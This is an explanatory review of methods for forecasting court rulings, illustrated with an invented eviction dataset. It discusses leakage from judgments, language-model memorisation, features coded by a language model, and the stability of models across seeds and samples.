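*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* compares most of these methods on 33,158 claims from 13,253 UK Employment Tribunal judgments. The input for each claim was a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging 81 tokens. Language models wrote both from the finished judgment. The task was to predict whether the claimant won (39.5% of claims), lost (48.8%) or got another result, such as an order for more evidence (11.7%).

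The researchers trained on 32,030 claims that DeepSeek, an inexpensive language model, had labelled, and tested on 1,128 that a human expert had labelled. No judgment contributed claims to both sets. They measured performance by macro-F1, which starts with an F1 score for each outcome:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For wins, precision is the share of predicted wins that were real, and recall is the share of real wins that the model predicted. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. With the outcome shares above, a model that always predicted a loss would have a macro-F1 of about 0.22.

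| Predictor | Labelled examples from the tribunal | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on three-word phrases | 32,030 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, few-shot | 5 | 0.54 |
| Law PhD students | 0 | about 0.51 |
| DeepSeek, zero-shot | 0 | 0.47 |

A linear model on embeddings also beat DeepSeek but did no better than the phrase model. The phrase model had thousands of examples of this tribunal's decisions, while the people and DeepSeek had almost none, so its higher score is not clear evidence that the more readable method is better. The examples probably mattered most for the "other" outcome, which makes up a third of the macro-F1 score and is hard to anticipate without knowing how often the tribunal issues such orders. The PhD students, who specialised in employment law, also worked from the 81-token summaries, so the comparison does not show that the model would beat a lawyer with the file.

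The study provides little evidence about small datasets. Its training set was more than a hundred times the size of the eviction collection, and with 300 rulings most three-word phrases would appear once or twice, if at all. DeepSeek v3.1, which the researchers chose for labelling partly for its low cost, was also not a leading model in 2026. The gap between 0.62 and 0.54 therefore comes from comparing plentiful labels with a modest language model, whereas someone with 300 rulings has few labels and can use a stronger language model.

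### Leakage

Leakage is information in the input that would not exist before the decision and that reveals the outcome. A judge writes the judgment after reaching a conclusion, so the wording often reflects that conclusion. "The claimant failed to" is an obvious example, but a summary can also reveal the outcome by including only the facts that mattered to the result.

Human annotators found signs of the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, although the summaries were meant to exclude it. Nearly every trained model scored higher on those claims than on the rest. The exception was a linear model that used only single words, so it could not represent a phrase such as "judgment for claimant".

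To measure how much the leak contributed, the researchers had DeepSeek go through all 5,000 phrases in the linear model's vocabulary and flag any that could disclose the result. It flagged 200. These phrases tended to have larger weights than the others, so the model had learned to rely on them. The researchers then ran three experiments:

| Phrases used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 0.623 |
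| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 0.561 |
| All 5,000 in training, the 200 removed in testing | 0.609 |
| The 200 removed in both training and testing | 0.616 |

The 200 phrases alone gave a higher score than DeepSeek or the law students did. Yet a model trained without them scored only 0.007 lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance with 1,128 test claims. The researchers conclude that finished judgments still contain useful information after the leaks are removed.

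That conclusion depends on the list of flagged phrases, which is unreliable. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, close to a coin toss. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a common claim about unpaid wages, which a worker makes long before any hearing. Some of the 0.561 may therefore come from legitimate information. Leaks that DeepSeek missed would also have stayed in the retrained model, so 0.616 does not measure how well the model would forecast new claims.

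The experiment does show a practical advantage of the linear model. Someone could audit its list of features and see from the weights which ones mattered. A researcher can also test a neural network by deleting suspect phrases from its input and seeing whether its score falls, but first has to know which phrases to suspect.

A list of obvious phrases will miss some subtle leaks. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes one at the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. The court typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and "alors que" when it overturns the ruling. Models trained on about 126,000 of its rulings reached 97% to 99% accuracy, and Zambrano suspects they did so by detecting drafting style.

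The surest remedy is to use documents written before the decision. *Shortcut Learning* cites an experiment on European Court of Human Rights cases in which performance dropped when researchers replaced judgment summaries with such documents. Part of the drop may have occurred because early documents can lack facts that come out later, but a lawyer making a forecast would lack those facts too.

### Small collections of judgments

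*Pretrained Language Models v. Court Ruling Predictions* (Vaudaux, Bazzoli and colleagues, 2023) used 987 French appeals about where the children of separated parents should live, a dataset of the size that most legal researchers have. The courts chose the mother in 50% of cases, the father in 33% and alternating residence in 17%. Because French judges scatter facts, reasons and conclusions through the text, law professors and trained assistants labelled every segment by hand, which let the researchers control exactly what each model received.

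The researchers tested several conventional classifiers on word and phrase counts, and three French BERT-family models, one of which, JuriBERT, had been pretrained on legal texts. To get around the models' length limit, they split each document into chunks and trained another network to combine them. They had about 670 rulings for training and 200 for testing.

| Input | Best word-count model | FlauBERT | CamemBERT | JuriBERT |
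|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and reasons | 57% | 51% | 52% | 48% |
| Facts, reasons and the first court's judgment | 56% | 48% | 49% | 55% |
| Appeal decision | 89% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Appeal decision and the first court's judgment | 74% | 95% | 92% | 96% |

Without the decision in the input, no model did much better than always predicting the mother. The 57% came from naive Bayes, one of the simplest models, and its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 64%. Pretraining on French gave no advantage. A researcher who used the whole document as input would have seen accuracy above 90% and might have concluded that the model could forecast decisions.

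In the rows that include the decision, a model sometimes has to combine two passages to tell who won, because some appeal decisions state only that the court confirms or overturns the earlier judgment. The pretrained models could do this and reached 92% to 96%, but word counts miss the connection between the passages. The best word-count model, a small neural network, fell from 89% to 74% when given the second passage, probably because the text then included the outcomes of both the earlier judgment and the appeal.

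The models failed on facts and reasons even though the text contained enough information to identify most rulings. Vaudaux and colleagues gave the same input for 100 cases to legal experts and laypeople, who got 89% to 96% right. Their success also means that this input was not a fair test of forecasting, because the judge's reasons point towards the conclusion. The models, which were small language models by current standards, could not follow reasoning that laypeople could. A modern large language model would probably do much better at this reading task, but that would be weak evidence that it could forecast the ruling from the parents' submissions.

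Other small collections give mixed results. Bertalan and Ruiz gathered 1,681 homicide and 786 corruption decisions from São Paulo and found that decision trees were among the most accurate models, along with two kinds of neural network. However, they kept only decisions with a clearly stated conviction or acquittal. If that statement stayed in the input, a tree could predict the outcome by finding a single word. Vaudaux and colleagues cite research on disputes between landlords and tenants in Quebec, in which pretrained models did better than linear ones. Neither word counts nor a fine-tuned language model is therefore always the better choice on small collections, and both can fail, as in the custody study.

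### Results with 2026 models

Newer language models do well when the answer is in the passage. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) compares methods for labelling passages of judgments by their role, such as procedural history, analysis or conclusion. A linear model trained on labelled passages from other cases, using counts of single words and two-word phrases, had a macro-F1 of 0.69 with five labels and 0.78 with four. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which received definitions of the labels but no examples, scored 0.75 and 0.80. With context from the rest of the case, it scored 0.79 and 0.84.

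Forecasting is harder. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court had found a violation in 17 of them, so always predicting a violation would have been right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 got 18 right with plain instructions and 17 with either of two more detailed sets of legal guidance. The facts came from the finished judgments, and the model also received a list of the precedents cited in the Court's assessment, which may have hinted at the outcome. Even with this help, it did not clearly beat the baseline. But 22 cases are too few to show that it has no forecasting ability, because the margin of error on its best result, 82%, is about 16 percentage points either way.

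Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, predicting how much money the same court awards for suffering and other non-financial harm once it has found a violation. They trained on 10,217 judgments, tested on 2,897 later ones, and withheld the Court's reasons for the amount.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) on extracted case features | €9,881 |
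| Fine-tuned language model on text and features | €10,074 |
| Best prompted model (Qwen3.5-9B) | €10,782 |
| Always predict the median training award | €11,006 |
| GPT-5.4 with step-by-step legal guidance | €16,266 |
| GPT-5.4 with plain instructions | €25,438 |

GPT-5.4 did much worse than a constant guess. Rare, very large awards strongly affect these averages, but its median error with guidance was also more than twice CatBoost's (€5,000 compared with €2,315). Some of the largest errors came from multiplying the award by the number of applicants. In a case with 90 applicants, the language model Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, or €5,000 each, but the Court awarded €12,500 in total. A model trained on past awards can learn that the Court does not simply multiply, whereas a prompted model must rely on its earlier training or a few examples in the prompt. Giving GPT-5.4 five similar earlier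 cases with their awards still left an average error of €22,051.

Pu and colleagues also gave two language-model agents the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning on compensation, and their average errors fell by about half, to roughly €8,800. Only part of this improvement is due to leakage. The Court's reasoning does not exist before the decision, but a lawyer making a forecast would know the amount claimed. Because the researchers added both at once, the effect of each is unknown.

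These results support training on the court's own record over prompting, but they do not support choosing an interpretable model. CatBoost is a black box, it was not significantly better than the fine-tuned language model, and the comparison included no short tree or small linear model. CatBoost also had over 10,000 cases to learn from. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and newer ones may forecast better.

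### Whether the model already knows the case

A prompted model may do well on a published judgment because the judgment was in its training data. Its test score can then overstate how well it would do on a new dispute, which has no published outcome. Leakage makes scores misleading in the same way, but with leakage the answer comes from the input rather than the training data.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) shows how much American case law current models can recall. In its test, a passage from a judgment cites an earlier case, and the model must choose that case's holding (the legal point it decided) from five candidates. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 74.4% of the time, compared with at most 20% for guessing.

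A model may have memorised the cases without relying on that memory. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) introduced a test in which a language model replaces the case names and citations in each passage with invented ones but leaves the legal reasoning unchanged. If accuracy falls, the model had been relying on its memory of the cases. *Commit or Abstain?* repeated the test on 500 passages, and the accuracy of the least affected models fell by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

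Changing the names is a weaker safeguard when forecasting an outcome, because unusual facts alone can identify a case. Testing on rulings published after the model's training data end is safer. Raina and colleagues tried to do this after finding in early experiments that models had memorised well-known cases. But GPT-5.4's training data run to August 2025 and the cases date from April 2025 onwards, so about half could have been included. They also had few cases, partly because they used only recent rulings.

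The Employment Tribunal researchers acknowledge the same risk for DeepSeek but did not test for it. GPT-5.4 evidently got little help from memory on the human rights awards, since it predicted them badly even though most of the test judgments were public before its training data end. For a small collection, a simple check is to give the model only the name, court and date of each case and ask who won. If its answers beat the baseline, its forecasts on those cases are not trustworthy. The risk is much lower for unpublished eviction files.

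### Letting a language model code the features

Prompted language models seem better at extracting facts from a text than at predicting a court's decision. This suggests using a language model to answer 12 fixed questions about each eviction file, such as whether the landlord's notice was defective, and then training a short decision tree or small linear model on the resulting table.

This hybrid replaces thousands of word features with 12 and treats "arrears" and "unpaid rent" as the same thing. A person can read the whole predictive step. If the language model's entry for a notice is wrong, the tenant's lawyer can correct it and recalculate the forecast. Nobody can follow how the language model arrived at its answer, but a person can check a claim about a notice against the file, unlike a direct forecast of the outcome.

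Zambrano's results suggest how large the gain could be. He used Llama 3.3, an open language model, to code about 30 features of French custody appeals, including what each parent had requested, where they lived and any history of abuse. The appeals came from the same national database as those of Vaudaux and colleagues. He trained separate models for each of 13 judges, on about 250 to 660 rulings per judge. In one set of runs, random forests had macro-F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.90 for individual judges. Vaudaux and colleagues had reached at most 0.54 using the text without the decision.

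Several weaknesses probably inflate those scores. Llama coded the features from finished judgments, and some features, such as whether the father is a fit parent, are close to the judge's conclusion. Zambrano compared Llama's coding of the outcomes with 500 hand-coded rulings but did not check its coding of the facts. Many cases also involve siblings, each with a separate ruling. He describes holding out 20% of the rulings but does not mention keeping siblings together, so a model could have been trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's. The highest random forest score comes from only 63 test rulings. All three of his predictive models were black boxes, so the study does not show how well a short tree would have done with the same table.

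In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the leakage by using only documents filed before the outcome. A language model answered fixed questions about 835,190 filings and orders in 102,721 American civil cases. Boosted trees then predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. They were right for 61% of documents in later cases, compared with 45% for always predicting settlement. A penalised linear model did somewhat worse. These results probably give a more realistic picture of forecasting from coded documents than Zambrano's scores, although the kinds of case differ and the dataset is very large.

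The final model can be easy to read even when its inputs are not. The most informative features for Lera and colleagues were plaintiffs' win rates in similar earlier cases, which were identified using embeddings. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a logistic regression with five inputs, each a score from another model. The score based on similar cases has a weight of 1.856, so raising it from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds that the court accepts the claim by 6.4. This effect is easy to calculate, but a claimant cannot learn from it which facts of the case mattered. Coding the facts themselves, as the 12 eviction questions do, avoids this problem.

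Coding mistakes are harder to avoid. Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *IBPS*, tested language models on 100 manually verified Indian bail judgments before using one to code 150,430. The model they chose scored 7.56 out of 10 for the quality of its coding, and the others scored between 6.1 and 7.0. The judgments were also incomplete, with only 34% giving a valid age and 29% an arrest date. If judges tend to mention age when it is a reason to grant bail, the presence of an age helps predict the outcome. The table therefore needs a separate code for "not mentioned", and the researcher needs to check whether that code predicts the outcome by itself.

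The effect of a mistake depends on whether it is related to the outcome. The table shows the weight that a logistic regression on the invented eviction data, with the notice as its only feature and no penalty, would learn under different kinds of coding error:

| Coding of the notice | Tenant wins when coded defective | Tenant wins when coded valid | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 55 of 100 | 35 of 200 | 1.75 |
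| 10% of codes wrong, at random | 53 of 110 | 37 of 190 | 1.35 |
| Seven valid notices coded defective, all in cases the tenant won | 62 of 107 | 28 of 193 | 2.09 |

Random errors make the feature look less important than it is. The errors in the last row are more dangerous, because a language model that reads the whole judgment might infer from the tenant's victory that something was wrong with the notice. Seven such errors in 300 rulings raise the feature's weight by a fifth and make the final model look more accurate when the test cases have the same fault. A new case has no judgment to infer from, so the advantage disappears. The final model would be fully readable, but its weights would not reveal the problem.

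The best protection is to give the language model only documents from before the decision, or at least to remove the judge's reasons and conclusion. The researcher can also ask it to quote the passage supporting each answer, to make checking quicker. In a small dataset, a person can check everything. Law students needed 14.1 minutes per file in the Los Angeles debt audit. At that rate, checking 300 eviction files would take about 70 hours. Checking 25 tenant wins and 25 landlord wins would take about 12 hours, but on average it would catch two of the seven errors.

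## Checking whether the model changes with the seed or the sample

A model's forecast for a tenant can change even when the tenant's case has not. One possible cause is the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices a program makes during training. A model has seed stability if it changes little when someone retrains it on the same data with different random choices. Another possible cause is the sample, because a researcher who had collected a different 300 eviction rulings, or coded a few of them differently, would have trained a different model. A model has sample stability if it changes little when some of the training cases change. A model can have one kind of stability without the other. Two models with the same accuracy can be wrong about different people, so a test score doesn't measure either kind.

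### Why logistic regression has one best answer

Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights is seed-stable because its loss has a single lowest point. Suppose two different sets of weights tied for the lowest loss, and consider the set halfway between them. The part of the loss that measures fit is convex, so at the halfway set it is no higher than its average at the two original sets. The penalty at the halfway set is strictly lower than the average of the two original penalties. For example, if one set gives a defective notice a weight of 1 and the other gives it 3, the penalties on that weight are λ and 9λ, which average 5λ, while the halfway weight of 2 has a penalty of only 4λ. The halfway set would therefore have a lower loss than either original set, which contradicts the assumption that they tied for the lowest. The intercept has no penalty, but the fit alone gives it a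 single best value. Any program that runs to completion therefore reaches the same model from any starting point.

A neural network has no such guarantee. In the eviction network with 20 hidden units, swapping two units and their weights leaves every forecast unchanged, so the best network has about 2.4 quintillion equally good versions. Averaging the weights of two versions usually gives a worse network, because it might blend a unit that responds to defective notices with one that responds to arrears. The loss also has separate low points where the networks make different forecasts, and the starting values and the order of the cases determine which one training reaches. A penalty on the weights reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

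Random choices can still affect logistic regression in practice. If cross-validation is used to choose λ, a different random split of the rulings can change λ and therefore the weights. Repeating the cross-validation over many splits mostly fixes this. The lasso can also have more than one solution. If two features are identical in all 300 rulings, dividing the weight between them in any proportion gives the same penalized loss.

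### How much each source of variation matters

Miller and Blume (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. They simulated people with five features, trained each kind of model 100 times on 500 of them, and recorded how much each person's predicted probability varied. In one set of runs they changed only the seed, and in another they drew a new sample each time. The table gives the width of the range containing the middle 95% of predictions, for people whose true probability was between 40% and 50%.

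| Model | Adjustable numbers | Range when the seed changes | Range when the sample changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 0 points | 26 points |
| Logistic regression with squares and products of features | 21 | 0 points | 41 points |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 281 | 11 points | 39 points |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 33,841 | 14 points | 49 points |

With new samples, all four had an average accuracy between 72% and 74%, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between them. In Miller and Blume's figures, the sample has more than three times as much effect as the seed, although they describe the two effects as comparable. A lawyer who retrains a network with several seeds and gets similar answers has therefore checked only the smaller source of variation.

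The logistic regression with 21 weights gives the same result with every seed because each dataset has a single best fit, but its predictions vary as much between samples as the smaller network's. The simulated outcomes came from a logistic formula, which favours plain logistic regression, but the networks' predictions again varied more on real data about deaths after heart attacks. With 5,000 training cases, the simulated ranges narrowed to 8 points for plain logistic regression and 13 to 15 for the networks.

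### Fine-tuned language models

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times, changing only the random seeds that set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the last layer. The standard deviation of the score was 6 to 10 points on three datasets with 2,500 to 8,600 training examples, but 0.3 points on one with 67,000. Some runs on the small datasets did no better than always giving the most common answer.

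Choosing the best seed can make a model look better than it is. On RTE, a small dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the best of 625 runs got 77.3% right, whereas earlier publications had reported about 70% for the same model. The scores are based on only 277 examples, so part of the gain probably comes from picking the run that happened to suit those examples.

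In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found that the failed runs, which many people had blamed on the shortage of data, were largely due to too few training steps. The usual recipe goes through the training data three times, so a smaller dataset means fewer steps. When they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each, many more runs failed. When they trained on the smaller datasets for as many steps as before, the failures almost disappeared, though accuracy was still lower than with all the data. In the failed runs, the corrections that training sends back through the network shrank to almost nothing before reaching the lower layers.

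Their remedy was to take smaller steps at the start of training and go through the data 20 times. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 25.6 points to 1.8. On RTE it fell only from 4.5 to 2.7, but average accuracy rose from 51% to 67%. The old recipe had looked fairly stable on RTE because so many of its runs had failed in the same way. Some variation remained, since runs that fitted the training examples equally well still differed on new ones.

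Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, compared individual answers as well as average scores. They trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Two runs gave the same answer on 98% of examples in a sentiment task, but on only 68% in a task about causes and effects. Accuracy on the second task had a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so some runs had probably still failed. The researchers mostly used the software's default settings, so they may not have applied the known remedy for such failures.

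Newer and larger models vary less in these experiments, but still enough to give misleading results. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters seemed to improve as its training set grew to 2,600 examples, with its error score falling from 0.049 to 0.035. One step of that improvement was statistically significant on the test set. With three new seeds, the improvement disappeared, and the average error was about 0.040 at every training size. A confidence interval calculated from the test cases accounts for chance in which cases are tested, but not for variation between training runs.

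Errors in the outcome labels can make the seed matter more. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes training Llama-2 after reversing 40% of the labels. With one seed its accuracy did not fall, with another it fell by 11%, and with a third the model collapsed. Few legal datasets have that many errors, but the "no violation" labels in the older European Court of Human Rights collection had a higher error rate.

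Fixing the seed does not always make a result reproducible. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs with the same seed varied as much as six runs with different seeds, because the software allowed the hardware's arithmetic to differ between runs. A researcher with 300 rulings can avoid most of these problems by leaving the language model unchanged and training a penalised logistic regression on its embeddings, because the regression has a single best set of weights.

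### A readable tree can change its first question

A greedy decision tree usually makes random choices only to break ties, so changing the seed almost never changes the tree. It is more sensitive to changes in the sample. Suppose that repair reports in the eviction data are more informative than in the earlier example, with tenants winning 60 of the 120 cases with a written report and 30 of the other 180. The tree still splits on the notice first, because that split reduces impurity more. A second coder then reviews the files and decides that three of the notices coded as defective, all in cases the tenant won, were valid.

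| | Wins with a defective notice | Wins with a valid notice | Impurity drop, notice | Impurity drop, repairs | First question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coding | 55 of 100 | 35 of 200 | 0.06250 | 0.05333 | Notice |
| Three rulings recoded | 52 of 97 | 38 of 203 | 0.05326 | 0.05333 | Repairs |

Changing one feature in 1% of the rulings is enough to change the tree's first question. In an unpenalised logistic regression with the notice as its only feature, the same change lowers the weight only from 1.75 to 1.61, and the estimated chance of winning with a defective notice from 55% to 54%. The tree changes more because its first question can use only one feature, even when another is nearly as good.

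New samples would often cause the same switch. If the original win rates are the true ones, and the errors in the two impurity drops are roughly independent, repairs would come first in about 36% of new samples of 300 rulings. In a short tree, changing the first split usually affects the forecasts because the later splits also change. It would not affect them if the tree split on both features in every branch. Searching for the best whole tree does not prevent this instability. With the invented error counts used earlier, GOSDT scored the four-leaf tree better than the seven-leaf tree by a margin equivalent to three training errors, which a new sample could reverse.

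### Why a forest is steadier

A random forest reduces this instability by averaging. Let σ² be the variance of one tree's prediction for a particular tenant, ρ the correlation between the predictions of two trees in the forest, and B the number of trees. Adding up the B variances and the B(B − 1) covariances, then dividing by B², gives

variance of the forest = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / B.

The two terms correspond to the two kinds of stability. The second term measures variation from the seed. Once the 300 rulings are fixed, the trees differ only through their own random choices, and these differences average out, so a researcher can make this term as small as necessary by adding trees. The first term measures the error that comes from peculiarities of the rulings themselves. More trees do not reduce this error, because all the trees learn from the same rulings and share it.

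Suppose one tree's prediction has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and ρ is 0.3. The seed contributes a standard deviation of 5.3 points in a forest of 10 trees, but only 0.7 in a forest of 500. The sample contributes 11 points in both forests. The 500-tree forest is therefore much steadier than one tree, but its predictions still vary considerably with the sample. Considering only a few random features at each question helps by lowering ρ.

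The black box, a forest, changes less in this comparison. Some of its trees already split on repairs first, so recoding three rulings changes the mix of trees rather than the whole model. But the forest has no single first question to give the tenant's lawyer as a reason. Averaging linear models does not cause this problem, because the average of several linear scores is another linear score with the averaged weights. A researcher can therefore average logistic regressions from many resamples and still have a model that a person can read.

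### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN does not train on the 300 rulings, which removes one source of randomness. *Robustness is Important* (2025) reports that running TabPFN again on the same table gives exactly the same predictions. But the predictions depend on the order of the columns and rows, which has no legal meaning. Reordering the columns shifted the predictions by about 3% with 20 known cases and by less than 1% with 4,000. Reordering the rows had a smaller effect.

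*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that column order could change accuracy by up to 8 points. This is one reason released models average their predictions over several orderings. But Mitra, another tabular foundation model, has no information about column position, so reordering the columns changes its predictions only by tiny numerical errors. Biloš and colleagues also removed most of the problem from TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 with small edits that did not reduce accuracy.

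Averaging makes the result depend on a seed again, because the software picks the versions of the table at random. *GOTabPFN* (2026) reports results from ten seeds for a TabPFN-based method on one medical dataset. Accuracy ranged from 86.6% to 88.2%, with an average of 87.2%. The method's headline score is the best of the ten, which ranks it above a competitor that scored 87.9%. The average would have ranked it below. A difference of one or two points can change a ranking even though it matters little to a user.

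The model can still change with the sample, since the known cases are its only information about local courts. Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*, gave TabPFN-3 different random samples of handwritten digits. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 4 points with one example of each digit and 0.1 points with 2,000 of each. Images are a poor guide to eviction rulings, but for both, accuracy should vary less between samples when there are more cases.

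A few rulings can also have a large influence. Biloš and colleagues found that TabPFNv2 bases its forecast largely on a weighted vote among a handful of rows with known outcomes. When they reversed the outcomes of the rows most similar to all the others, its accuracy fell by 3.7 points, a larger drop than for an ordinary neural network retrained on the same corrupted data. A coding error in a typical eviction case could therefore do more harm than one in an unusual case. Pretraining should still reduce variation between samples overall, but nobody appears to have measured this on court decisions.

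### The Rashomon set

The two eviction trees, one starting with the notice and the other with repairs, fit the data about equally well. The Rashomon set is the collection of all such models. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible but credible accounts of one crime. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, give the usual definition. For a chosen kind of model and a tolerance ε, the set contains every model with

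training error ≤ lowest training error + ε.

With 300 rulings and ε at 0.01, the set contains every small tree that makes at most three more errors than the best one. If the best tree makes 66 errors, the set includes every small tree with 69 or fewer. Manchanda and colleagues use sets of this kind in their Harris County study.

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues use the Rashomon set to explain why simple models often do well. They argue that noisy outcomes tend to make the set larger, and that a large set is likely to contain a simple model.

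A short calculation shows how noise can enlarge the set. Suppose chance reverses each outcome with probability q, for example because a party misses a hearing. A model's expected error becomes

q + (1 − 2q) × (error without the noise).

If q is 0.2, noise raises one model's error from 10% to 26% and another's from 11.5% to 26.9%. The better model's error rises more, so the gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9, and the weaker model enters a Rashomon set with a tolerance of one point.

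The second step depends on how simple models are spread among complicated ones. Suppose every complicated model has a simple model close to it, meaning one that makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include some complicated model and everything close to it, it must also include a simple model. A greedy program can miss that simple model, so the researcher may still have to search for it.

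This makes a good simple model likely but not certain. There may be no linear model that closely approximates a rule combining two facts, however noisy the outcomes are. The argument also applies only to the models and features that the researcher considered. A pretrained model that reads the full eviction files could be more accurate than every model in the set, because some of the apparent noise in a table of 12 features comes from information that the table leaves out.

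### When equally good models disagree about a person

When many models are equally accurate, the choice among them can change a tenant's forecast. Under the earlier rule, short and long tenancies need different forms, and the tenant wins exactly when the form is wrong. If there are 25 cases of each of the four combinations of tenancy and form, a linear model can get at most three combinations right. Four different linear models do this, each failing on a different combination, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 of the 100 tenants, and every tenant would get a different forecast from at least one of the four. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses an example with this structure.

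Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the Rashomon set would reverse the best model's forecast. Discrepancy is the largest share of forecasts that would change if the researcher replaced the best model with one other model from the set. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a case, one of them must be wrong, so the discrepancy can be at most twice the best model's error plus ε. For the eviction tree with 66 errors, this limit is 45%.

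They applied these measures to eight American datasets on rearrest and failure to appear, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Singh and Castillo later studied releases from prisons in Catalonia, where a risk score called RisCanvi has informed decisions about prisoners since 2009. They built 78 readable point scores that predict whether someone will return to prison within five years.

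| Data | Models compared | People with conflicting forecasts | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, any rearrest | All linear models within one point of the best | 44% | Up to 17% |
| COMPAS, any rearrest | Near-best models among 1,100 penalised logistic regressions | 10% | Up to 7% |
| Catalan releases in 2019 | 78 point scores | About 30% | 9% on average |

The 44% is a worst case. Marx and colleagues built a separate model for each person, designed to reverse that person's forecast with as few errors as possible, and an analyst would rarely arrive at such a model by accident. The 10% is too low because those logistic regressions differ only in the kind and strength of their penalty. The Catalan figure is incomplete because Singh and Castillo found their 78 models in a time-limited search and considered only models in which every risk factor counts in the expected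 direction and error rates are similar across groups.

The Catalan models agreed on most people even though their weights differed widely. They disagreed mostly on people close to the threshold between the two predictions. This suggests that models differ more often in the reasons for a forecast than in the forecast itself. The point scores had a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, against 70.7% for CatBoost, which also supports the first half of the Rashomon argument.

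Conflicts affect some groups more than others. For violent rearrest in the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found conflicting forecasts for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports simulations in which conflicts were more common for minority groups and for unusual people near the threshold.

All these studies had thousands of cases. With 300 rulings, one percentage point is three errors, which is far too few to rule out a model. A realistic tolerance would be larger, and the share of tenants with conflicting forecasts would probably be larger too.

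### A resampling procedure

A researcher can check the stability of any of these models by repeating the entire training process, including the choice of features and settings. Keeping the settings from the first run would hide part of the variation. For the eviction data, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train on the same 300 rulings with at least 25 seeds, the number Mosbach and colleagues used, and repeat one seed several times to see whether it gives the same result. For a tabular foundation model, also shuffle the columns and rows.
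2. Draw 300 rulings at random from the 300, allowing repeats, and train on them. Do this 200 times. Each draw contains about 190 different rulings, and the model forecasts the ones left out.
3. Whenever cross-validation chooses a setting within a draw, keep all copies of a ruling in the same group. Otherwise the model trains and tests on the same case.
4. Change a few feature codes at random, at the rate at which two coders disagree, and train again.

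Five-fold cross-validation can't replace the second step, because any two of its training sets share three-quarters of their rulings. Three seeds are too few for the first step. *AQLoRA* reports that one method's variance was 71 times as large as another's with three seeds each, but 1.9 times as large with four.

The researcher needs to record more than the spread of accuracy. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, found that measures of instability can disagree, particularly when models are fairly stable. Miller and Blume recommend two measures for each person: the range containing the middle 95% of predictions, and the share of pairs of runs that give opposite predictions. If 80 of 100 runs predict that the landlord wins and 20 that the tenant wins, 32% of the pairs disagree. For an interpretable model, the first question, the features that remain and the sign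 of each weight are also worth recording.

There is no accepted limit for any of these measures, so the level that matters depends on the use:

- **Comparing models:** if the scores vary across seeds by as much as one model leads another, the lead is not evidence that it is better.
- **Forecasting a case:** a wide range matters most when it crosses the point at which the lawyer would change the advice. In the heart-attack data, the networks varied most for high-risk patients, who were so far above the 7% treatment threshold that the decision often stayed the same.
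- **Giving reasons:** if the first question or the sign of a weight changes in many runs, the researcher should not present it as a finding about the court, even when the forecasts are stable.

Averaging over seeds fixes instability caused by the seed, but not instability caused by the sample. To reduce the effect of the sample, a researcher can use fewer features or a stronger penalty, average over resamples, or code more cases.

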